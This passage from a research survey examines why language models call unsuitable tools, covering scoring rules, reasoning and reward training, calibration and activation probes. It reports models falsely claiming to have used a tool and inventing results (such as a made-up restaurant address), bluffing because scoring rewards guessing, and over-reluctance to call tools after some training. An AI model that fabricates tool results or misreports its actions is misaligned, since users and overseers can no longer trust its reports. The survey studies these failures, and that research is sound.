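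### When a call is the better bet

Suppose a model assigns a call probability *p* of fulfilling the request. The scoring rule gives 1 point for a successful call and 0 for a failed call or a refusal.

```
expected score of calling   = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
expected score of declining = 0
```

Calling scores better on average than declining whenever *p* is above zero. If the model estimates a 2% chance that "student records" include grades, it should call the records tool. When *p* is zero because the tool can't help, both choices earn zero, so the model still has no reason to decline.

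Now let a wrong call cost *c* points.

```
expected score of calling = p − c(1 − p)

calling beats declining when   p − c(1 − p) > 0
                               p(1 + c) > c
                               p > c / (1 + c)
```

With a penalty *c* of 0.5, the break-even point is 0.5/1.5, or one third. It rises to one half when *c* is 1 and to nine tenths when *c* is 9. The right penalty, and therefore the right threshold, depends on the tool. Fetching a student's record for no reason does little harm, but issuing a refund in error can be expensive.

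Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, use a rule of this kind to score agents. A completed task earns 20 points, a failed one earns 0, and a "hallucination" costs 10. Their term covers unsuitable and invented tools, but also badly formatted calls, made-up arguments and pointless repeats. Dividing by 20 gives a *c* of 0.5, so an agent that wants the best score should make a call only if its chance of success exceeds one third. (The rule also deducts a point for each surplus call, up to ten, which raises the threshold for a single wrong call to about 35%.)

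A penalty helps only if the model's estimate of *p* is about right. A model that puts the chance at 60% when it is really 5% will still call the tool under this rule, and will lose points nearly every time.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about factual questions. They compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. To illustrate the guessing, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

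Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks treat "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including SWE-bench, where a model has to repair software and scores only if its fix passes the tests. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though its grading guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer with made-up content. They point out that giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing reliable, a guess still scores better on average than an admission of ignorance.

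Their proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question itself. A test would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the break-even rule solved for the cost instead of the probability. A threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula yields 3.)

The proof shows what a score-maximising model would do, but it explains real models only if the scores also shape their training. That could happen if developers choose training methods by their benchmark results, or use the same right-or-wrong signal as the reward in reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human preferences. According to the paper, people who compare responses often prefer a confident, fluent one to a hedged one, so a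 plausible fabrication can be rated higher than an honest admission. If so, a model would do better to bluff convincingly than to decline, even with no chance of being right.

The argument also applies to some tool benchmarks more than others. BFCL gives full credit for not calling a tool on its irrelevance questions. Suppose a model assigns probability *p* to one of the tools fitting, and would call it correctly if so. Calling then earns *p* on average and not calling earns 1 − *p*, so the model should call only if *p* is above one half. Tests in which every task has a solution reward calling regardless of *p*, because declining is never correct there.

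### Models that can only call

Xu and colleagues argue that earlier research mostly trained models to choose better among actions that were all tool calls. If no tool fits the request, all of those actions are wrong, and even a model that expects every call to fail would have to make one. Xu and colleagues' own method adds other actions, such as talking to the user.

Taken literally, this applies to few deployed models, because a language model can normally write a sentence instead of a call. It does apply when a developer's settings force a call. It also describes training in which every example ends in a call. The model can still decline in principle, but its training data has given it no practice at declining when tools are in the prompt.

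### Models that ask or make up an answer instead

When2Call's results partly contradict the idea that models learn to call a tool whenever one is available. Llama 3.1 70B fits that pattern, but on out-of-scope requests the Qwen models and xLAM 7B usually avoided the call, mostly asking a follow-up question instead and sometimes making up an answer. xLAM 7B did this even though the xLAM family was trained on the kind of data that supposedly encourages calling.

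But their questions weren't random. The next table gives the share of requests on which each model chose to ask the user a question, calculated from Ross and colleagues' published counts.

| Model | Request complete, tool available | Required detail missing | No suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 4% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 13% | 64% | 46% |
| xLAM 7B | 30% | 60% | 44% |

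The two Qwen models replied with a question more than three times as often when no tool fitted as when a suitable tool was available and no details were missing. They evidently detected some sign that a call would be wrong, but they responded much as they did to a missing detail and hardly ever replied that they could not answer. xLAM 7B's pattern looks more like a general tendency to reply with questions, since it also did so on 30% of requests that had a suitable tool and all the necessary details.

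A narrower version of the data explanation fits these results better. The training sets may lack examples that end with the model admitting it cannot meet the request, rather than examples without a call in general. Ross and colleagues suspect that follow-up questions were scarce too, but people often ask for details in ordinary conversation, so a model could learn to do this elsewhere. The xLAM family's data accepted an empty call as correct, but an empty call does not include such an admission.

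Scoring explains the made-up answers more easily than the clarifying questions. A made-up answer has some chance of passing a right-or-wrong test, but a request for clarification has none, as Kalai and colleagues note, so on a single-turn test it scores no better than declining. In a longer conversation, a question lets the task continue while declining ends it, so a rule that scores only the final outcome would favour asking whenever there is any chance that the user's reply will help. This conjecture could explain why Qwen asks so many questions, but it can't be tested with the When2Call data.

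The test may also explain part of the pattern. The models ranked four answers that Mixtral had written, and a polite question may be more probable text than an admission of inability. Ross and colleagues compared this method with free replies only for models they had trained, so their comparison doesn't show whether this affected the results for Qwen or xLAM.

Training a model to call tools less often is therefore not enough, although none of this makes force-fitting rare in these models. Without examples of plainly admitting that no tool fits, the model may instead ask more questions that the user can't usefully answer.

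## Experiments on whether reasoning training makes the problem worse

Gaps in the training data and scoring rules that give nothing for declining could affect any tool-using model. Many models now also go through reasoning training, which makes them reason in writing before they answer. In experiments that Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *The Reasoning Trap*, models with this training were worse at recognising that they lacked a tool. This is surprising, because a model that works through the description of the student-records tool field by field ought to notice that grades aren't there. But the models the researchers trained also received a reward only for success, so the reward, rather than the reasoning, may have made them worse.

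### SimpleToolHalluBench

To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues built a small benchmark called SimpleToolHalluBench. They took 349 tools from a safety benchmark for agents and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. Annotators then removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, which left 296 tools.

Each tool appears in two tests. In the no-tool test, the model receives no tools, and the user asks for a tool by name ("Please use the get_restaurant_address tool"). In the unrelated-tool test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model receives a single tool that can't do it. For example, one user wants to run a DNA analysis script, and the only tool changes a vehicle's route.

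Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the replies. A reply fails if it calls the unrelated tool, invents a tool, claims to have used one, or simply answers the question, since any such answer must be made up. The failure rate therefore covers more than force-fitting. In one failure, Qwen2.5-7B said that it had used the restaurant tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Yin and colleagues checked some of the judgements by hand and agreed with "the vast majority", but give no figure.

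Two features of the benchmark probably raise the failure rates. In the no-tool test, the user names a tool, which implies that it exists, so the test partly measures whether a model will accept a false premise. In the unrelated-tool test, the system prompt tells the model to make function calls if needed and never mentions declining. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

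### Training on tools and on school mathematics

In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that each require several tools. The model had to reason in writing before calling a tool. Its average reward on held-out SynTool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its failure rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% on the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% on the unrelated-tool test. Adding an instruction not to use any tools that weren't explicitly provided reduced these rates only to 87.5% and 98.9%.

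The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times, then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose only success earns a point, and four attempts produce one successful call, two failed calls and a refusal. The average is 0.25, so the successful call is 0.75 above it, while the refusal is 0.25 below it, the same as each failed call. Every SynTool task comes with tools that can solve it, so a refusal never scores above the average.

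To test whether the model had merely overlearned tool use, Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both failure rates again rose over about 400 training steps. They infer that reinforcing confident step-by-step reasoning gives a model a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible made-up details.

The experiment shows that training can cause the harm even without tool data. But it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the reward. GSM8K problems all have answers, so this training never rewarded the model for admitting ignorance either.

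### Training without written reasoning

To isolate the effect of the reasoning, Yin and colleagues repeated the SynTool training with the same data, reward and settings, but let the model call tools without writing any reasoning first.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failed, no tool | Failed, unrelated tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool training without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
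| Tool training with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

They conclude that the increase is "most closely associated with the reasoning step itself". The last column weakens this conclusion, because the reward rose by 0.23 with reasoning but only 0.06 without it. The two runs therefore also differ in how much the model learned, and training that barely improved the model on the training tasks might also have little effect on its behaviour elsewhere.

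A fairer test would compare the runs at equal reward, for example by taking the reasoning run when it reached 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 100 steps, so this should be possible. Reasoning may still matter. The reasoning run gained about four times as much reward as the other, but its failure rate on the no-tool test rose about eight times as much. On the unrelated-tool test, its failure rate rose about five times as much, though the rate could not go above 100%.

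Yin and colleagues also considered whether the training had simply made the model worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell only slightly, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4. Its score on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5. The model had become better at using tools but much worse at recognising when it had none that would work, as one would expect if it had practised only on solvable tasks.

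### Comparisons of finished models

Yin and colleagues then compared existing models with and without reasoning. The reasoning versions of two models had learned by distillation, or imitating the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Two others have a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off. The remaining four come as separate standard and reasoning models.

| Model | Comparison | No tool, without → with reasoning | Unrelated tool, without → with reasoning |
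|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Separate models | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Separate models | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Separate models | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
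| Kimi K2 | Separate models | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much alone. With 296 questions per test, two rates near 50% must differ by about eight percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen3-32B's rise from 46.6% to 50.7% is only about half that, while Qwen3-8B's rise from 36.2% to 56.8% is far larger. On the no-tool test, switching on thinking added about four failures for Qwen3-8B and 11 for Qwen3-32B.

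Still, all 16 comparisons go in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance. They also include open models with up to a trillion parameters, whereas the model Yin and colleagues trained themselves has seven billion.

Part of the rise on the unrelated-tool test might come from a difference in prompts, though. The prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think first and then make function calls, while the prompt for the other models left out the thinking step. This can't explain the rise on the no-tool test, where every model received the same one-line prompt.

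The distilled models are also not retrained versions of the standard models beside them. DeepSeek made one from a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other from the version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions. Some of the large gaps in the first two rows may come from those starting points.

Only the thinking switch leaves the model unchanged, so it tests the effect of writing out reasoning before an answer rather than the effect of the training that taught the model to do so.

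### Contrary results from the thinking switch

*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke and colleagues, 2026) used the same switch and found that thinking helps. It gave Qwen3-4B requests with either no tool or one plausible but wrong tool, much as in SimpleToolHalluBench. With a neutral system prompt, thinking reduced wrong calls from 29.7% to 0.7%, but slightly increased the share of cases where the model failed to make a call it needed, from 17.3% to 19.1%. With a prompt that warned against unsuitable calls, thinking reduced wrong calls from 34.4% to 1.9% but raised missed calls from 2.8% to 15.7%. Ke and colleagues therefore describe thinking as making the model less likely to call tools in general, rather than better at judging when to call them.

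*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used harder mismatches, in which each tool's parameters match the details in the request but the tool serves a different purpose. For example, a user asks about a PlayStation game and the tool looks up Nintendo Switch games. Thinking cut wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. Reasoning also helped six of the nine models that Tzanis and Klontzas compared.

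The results may conflict because the studies score failures differently. These three studies count only calls, whereas Yin and colleagues also count made-up answers and false claims to have used a tool. If reasoning led a model to replace some wrong calls with invented answers, the call rate would fall while the failure rate on SimpleToolHalluBench stayed the same or rose. This explanation is a guess, because Yin and colleagues don't break their failures down by type. But the studies together show that writing out reasoning does not reliably make models call unsuitable tools more often.

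Contrary to Yin and colleagues, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) argues that models call irrelevant tools because they cannot reason well enough. It reports that leading models avoided a call on an average of 80.2% of BFCL's irrelevance questions, and that error rates for open models reached 37.5%. These scores are weak evidence for the claim, because poor training data or a badly chosen reward could produce them just as easily.

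### Rewarding a model for declining

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) summarises Yin and colleagues' findings as a trade-off between reliability and capability that has no known solution. But Yin and colleagues tried only prompts and preference training as remedies, and list changes to the reward among the methods they did not explore.

Rewards that give nothing for declining remain in use. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a reward that, as the paper notes, has no positive term for correct abstention. An agent that fails a task can still earn up to 0.3 points for making some of the required calls. Giving up at once earns nothing, so the reward favours attempting a task over declining it, even when success is impossible. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) similarly criticises rewards based only on the final answer because they do not penalise needless calls. It deducts points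 for each call that a judge model considers unnecessary, but this addresses tool overuse rather than missing tools.

The cleanest comparison of different rewards comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models on competition problems, each ending with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In one version of the training, all the problems were meant to be solvable, so that reply never earned a reward. In the other, they replaced 10% of the problems with versions that lacked some necessary information, and gave full credit for "I don't know" on those. The models reasoned in writing in both versions.

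After the standard training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered that it didn't know on 8% of a separate set of unanswerable word problems. After training with the 10% replacement, it did so on 85%. The improvement carried over to factual questions with no known answer, where the rate rose from 9% to 99%. Llama 3.1 8B improved almost as much.

The method lowered Qwen's accuracy from 90% to 85% on GSM8K and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems, though accuracy stayed at 72% on another set. It also did little for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which still admitted ignorance on only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. But for three of the four models, a modest change in what the training rewarded nearly reversed the behaviour, and the models still wrote out their reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training itself makes a model unable to admit its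 limits.

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with tools. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which already reasons before it answers, on When2Call's training questions. The model received the highest reward for choosing the right one of When2Call's four responses, one of which is admitting that it can't help. It received partial credit for asking a follow-up question when it should have declined. It also received points for writing its reasoning in the expected format, so reasoning remained part of the training.

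They tried a plain version of this reward and a version called TRUST, which gives more credit when the model is more confident in the right decision than in the wrong one.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking | When2Call accuracy | Invented tools | False direct answers | BFCL irrelevance | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% | 79.2% | 52.0% |
| Plain reward | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% | 82.4% | 22.8% |
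| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% | 84.8% | 49.6% |

Both versions greatly reduced invented tools, whereas rewarding only success had increased them in Yin and colleagues' experiments. But the plain reward had serious side effects. The model gave more made-up answers, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell by more than half. Zhou and colleagues found on a further test that it had also become too reluctant to use tools. TRUST avoided most of these problems. The model invented more tools with TRUST than with the plain reward, but its overall accuracy rose much more. The When2Call figures may overstate the improvement from both versions, because the training questions came from the same benchmark. On BFCL's irrelevance questions, the gains were only three to six points.

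Two other studies support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained four models on about 13,500 tasks. In 1,122 of these, the right response was to make no call, and a model that made none earned full marks. All four models then improved by 0.5 to 15 points on BFCL conversations in which a needed function is missing. Most also improved on other kinds of conversation, so general progress could explain much of the gain. Granite 4.1 8B is the most suggestive case because it gained 6.5 points on missing functions while its scores on the other three kinds fell slightly. But Abdelaziz and colleagues didn't test training without the credit for making no call, and a model would earn that credit whether it honestly refused or made up an answer.

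*ASTRA* (2026) changed the tool list instead of the reward. It added irrelevant tools during reinforcement learning, and agents got better at recognising which tools to ignore. But the right tools were still on the list, so the agents practised choosing a tool rather than declining to use one.

The evidence from these studies points more to rewarding only success than to reasoning itself as the cause, at least in reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the distilled models less directly, because they learned by imitation and received no reward of their own. They may have copied DeepSeek-R1's habits, or their training examples may have included few cases where a model admits it cannot do a task. Reasoning could also make the problem worse without being its source. If it helps a model earn more reward, it may also help the model learn whatever else the reward encourages, including never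 declining a request.

Testing this would require training one model in four ways on the same tools, with and without written reasoning and with and without credit for declining, and comparing the results at equal task performance. Yin and colleagues trained the two versions without credit for declining, but the two differed in task performance. Zhou and colleagues trained the version with both reasoning and credit for declining, but used a different model and different tasks.

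## Measurements of confidence and of activations inside the model

Force-fitting could reflect either of two faults. The model might be wrongly confident that the records tool returns grades, or it might detect the mismatch and call the tool anyway. A model with the first fault needs to learn what its tools do, while one with the second needs practice at acting on the mismatches it detects. Both faults produce calls that look the same, so researchers have looked for further evidence by asking models how confident they are and by examining their activations, the numbers they compute before they write.

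### Calibration

A penalty for wrong calls relies on the model being calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it claims 90% confidence but gets only 30 right, which is 50%. On the other 40 it claims 60% and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The expected calibration error averages the two gaps, weighting each by its share of the questions:

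```
0.6 × |0.90 − 0.50| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.55| = 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26
```

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. This model got 52 of the 100 answers right, so it could also have scored 0 by giving every answer a confidence of 52%, but its confidence would then be no help in deciding which answers to trust. Researchers therefore often report a second measure, AUROC, for how well a score separates two groups. Here it would be the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

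### Confidence after a search and after running code

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools make a model overconfident. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, where a well-calibrated model would have low confidence.

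| Tool and test | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, while code lowered it. But even the model trained to use code was about 87% to 89% confident when it was wrong, about as confident as the model answering factual questions without a tool. The code-trained model's expected calibration error was 0.69 on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, compared with 0.53 for the search-trained model on Natural Questions. On the easier MATH-500 it was only 0.15, so calibration depends heavily on how difficult the questions are. The design also ties each tool to one subject, which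 makes it hard to separate the effect of searching from the effect of answering factual questions.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat the existence of results as support for its answer. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the student-records tool should behave like search, because it returns a genuine record with no sign that the record lacks what the user wanted.

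They also trained models to report their confidence more accurately. In their reward, *q* is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *a* and *b* are positive constants.

```
right answer:  1 + a × (1 − (1 − q)²)
wrong answer:  −b × q²
```

The reward is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, and it is lowest when the model is wrong and confident. On a set of factual questions outside the training data, training with this reward reduced the 3B model's calibration error from 0.61 to 0.19, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.6%. A simpler reward, which gave a right answer with no confidence the same score as a wrong one, reduced the error further but nearly halved accuracy on Natural Questions. As with over-refusal, a model can learn to be less confident and become less useful as a result. With the first reward, calibration error on AIME 2024 was still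 0.57.

### Calling too often and too seldom

*Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of confidence, a model's confidence that it can answer without a tool. It uses "over-tool-reliance" for calling a tool when the model could have answered without it, and "overconfidence" for not calling a tool when one was needed. The tools were a calculator for arithmetic, a search system for trivia, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, for mathematics problems.

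| Model and tool | Right with no tool | Share of questions with a call | Right when free to choose | Right when forced to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, calculator | 63.0% | 75.0% | 90.3% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search | 62.5% | 78.0% | 89.5% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4% | 50.1% | 73.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, calculator | 67.0% | 83.4% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, search | 51.1% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 94.7% |
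| Qwen2.5 7B, DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9% | 24.5% | 77.1% | 96.2% |

(The second column of figures shows how often the model called when free to choose.)

Llama could solve 63% of the arithmetic questions unaided but called the calculator on 75% of them, so it made needless calls on at least 38%. The same calculation gives at least 50% for Qwen. With DeepSeek-R1 as the tool, the main fault was calling too rarely. Qwen asked it for help on only a quarter of the problems and got 77% right, when it could have got 96% right by always asking. Xu and colleagues found that the model used tools at nearly the same rate on questions it usually got right alone as on those it usually got wrong.

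Fine-tuning improved this. Each model first answered the training questions several times without tools, and was then trained to answer directly where it was usually right and to call the tool elsewhere. Llama's calculator calls fell from 75% to 45% of questions, while its accuracy rose to 96.7%. Its calls to DeepSeek-R1 rose slightly, to 55.5%, and its accuracy in that setting rose from 73.1% to 93.1%.

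Both studies always supplied a tool suited to the question. They measured the model's confidence in its answer and its reliance on unaided ability, not how sure it was that the tool fitted. A model can choose the right search tool but be overconfident in an answer taken from a poor page, and it can call the records tool for grades with little confidence that the call will work. Xu and colleagues note that a model must call a tool such as a weather service because the tool holds information the model cannot have. Grades are also information of this kind, so knowing how well it handles arithmetic or trivia does not help the model with a request for them.

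### Reading activations with a linear probe

Stated confidence is itself something the model writes, and may not reflect how it reached its decision. The alternative is to look at its activations. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers, and the list at the end of the prompt feeds into the first word of the reply. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on such lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

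```
probability = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)
```

Here the *h* values are the activations, *w* and *b* are fitted to labelled examples, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. If the probe works on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, applied this approach to predicting whether a model needs a tool. Their benchmark, When2Tool, contains calculations, factual questions and procedures to trace, each at three levels of difficulty. The calculations range from easy sums, such as adding 20 and 20, to multiplying numbers in the trillions. They had each model attempt every task without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained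 a probe on the activations from 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others.

Across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. An AUROC of 0.95 means that, given a random task that needs a tool and a random one that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher 95% of the time. Within a single level of difficulty, its AUROC never fell below 0.83, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

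The models' behaviour was much cruder. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced both useful and needless calls. When Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

A remedy called Probe&Prefill uses the probe to choose how the model's reply begins. If the probe indicates that no tool is needed, software starts the reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it starts the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model then writes the rest. The method cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

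The probe's accuracy shows that a model's activations can help predict when it needs a tool, but not that models "already know" this, as Sun and colleagues conclude. The researchers trained the probe on labels they got by checking the model's answers, which gave it outside information about where the model fails. The probe may be detecting features such as very long numbers, which the model represents but has not learned to associate with its own errors.

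Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. By this standard, four small models made the wrong choice about whether to call a tool in 26.5% to 54% of arithmetic problems and 31% to 42% of factual questions. The researchers trained one probe on the models' activations to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the last layers, just before the reply, the two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. In most of the errors, the first probe correctly predicted whether a tool was necessary, but the model did the opposite of what was needed.

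The method partly determines this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the model registers its limits and ignores them. The method trains the need probe to predict the true need, then treats the probe's output as what the model recognises. The more accurate the probe is, the more errors the method must attribute to the step from recognition to action, and with a perfect probe it would attribute all of them to that step. The need signal was also harder to read on factual questions, whose wording indicates less about their difficulty than the length of a sum does.

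### Why need is not coverage

When2Tool always provides the correct tool, so its probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, not whether any supplied tool can do the job. The request for student 4417's grades scores high on need, because no model could know them, but the records tool doesn't cover it. Probe&Prefill would presumably start the reply with "I need to use a tool for this question", which is true but would encourage the model to call the records tool anyway.

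A probe of coverage would have to predict whether the listed tools can fulfil the request. Several studies have tested probes for something similar. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong calls by 18 models, using activations from the end of each finished call. For most of the models analysed, AUROC exceeded 0.80 across most layers. For models of about eight billion parameters, a simpler check based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words averaged only 0.62. Probes trained on some types of error also detected others, which suggests a fairly general signal that a call is wrong. But the questions came from parts of BFCL where a suitable function exists, so the errors were mostly of other kinds, such as wrong argument values. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool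 Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) report up to 86.4% accuracy for a similar detector, but they count unsuitable tools, malformed arguments and failures to call a tool together as "hallucinations".

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a model chooses. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then matched a new request to the closest average. In one check they shuffled the tool list, which sometimes changed the model's choice even for the same request and tools. For Gemma 3 4B, the closest average matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times, so the activations carried some information about the model's choice as well as the request. Qwen 3 4B tied at 76 each, and Llama 3.1 8B's result of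 92 to 80 didn't pass the test that the researchers had set in advance. The method also can't detect when no tool fits a request, because the closest average always belongs to some tool.

In their controls, a separate text encoder that saw only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as the model's activations did. Success at this task may therefore reflect the topic of the request rather than the model's choice, which is a concern for other probe studies too. In the same study, requests almost midway between two tools were more likely to produce a wrong call, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. Most of that signal came from differences between the tool lists. Knowing only which lists had several tools with example requests gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 without any model, and within those lists the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

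Ke and colleagues studied the right kind of request in their experiments with the thinking switch, where the model had either no tool or a plausible but wrong one. Their title states that a few neurons reveal when models misuse tools. But a signal that predicts misuse could come from the mismatch between request and tool, or just from the model's approaching decision to call. To separate these, a researcher could give the model the same grades request twice, once with the records tool and once with a real grades tool, and examine the cases where it makes a call both times. The topic of the request and the decision to call would then be the same in both conditions. If a probe could still distinguish the conditions, and also worked on tools absent from its training data, the model's activations would encode the mismatch even though the model makes the call.

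### Activations after reasoning training

To find the source of the extra failures in their reasoning-training experiments, Yin and colleagues first measured how far training on school mathematics had changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure and 0 when they have nothing in common. On mathematics prompts, the similarity between the original and trained models stayed above 0.9 in every layer. On prompts from their tool benchmark, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They describe this as a collapse of the model's tool representations.

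The measure shows how much the activations changed, but not whether the change was harmful. The comparison also lacks prompts that involve neither mathematics nor tools, so the activations may have shifted on any prompt unlike the training problems. A result in the paper's appendix also weakens the explanation. In the model trained on tool tasks, similarity fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the early layers for both tool and mathematics prompts. That model failed nearly all of the paper's benchmark, yet its activations on tool prompts had changed less than those of the mathematics-trained model.

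Yin and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to separate correct responses from hallucinated ones using the model's activations. They report accuracy minus 0.5, so that guessing scores 0. The best scores, just over 0.14, came from layer 20 onwards in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The classifiers averaged only 0.02 on the layers' attention outputs and 0.04 on their feed-forward outputs.

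A score of 0.14 means that the classifier was right about 64% of the time, but this may overstate how much it learned from the activations. If 64 of every 100 responses were hallucinated, a classifier that always answered "hallucinated" would get the same score without using the activations, and Yin and colleagues don't report the proportions. They also don't mention testing the classifier on separate examples, and a classifier with thousands of weights can memorise quirks of its training data. The labels record how the model responded, not whether a tool fitted, so the classifier may detect only the coming response and not its cause. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete causal account.

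Changing a model's activations and observing its behaviour gives stronger evidence about causes. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a single pattern that, when added to a model's activations, raises or lowers how often it calls tools, including six tools that were not used to find the pattern. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces the origin of a similar pattern. On its account, the agent's standing prompt creates a tendency to call tools, and the meaning of the user's request suppresses that tendency when no call is wanted.

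If that is how the decision works, a model can force-fit a request without any false belief about the tool. A question about tomorrow's weather would suppress the call to the records tool, but a request for grades might not, because it closely resembles requests the tool does serve. This is a conjecture, since the suppression might depend on need alone. Weakening the tendency to call would reduce force-fitting either way, but it would probably also make the model skip some calls it should make.

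## How preference optimisation learns from correct and incorrect reasoning

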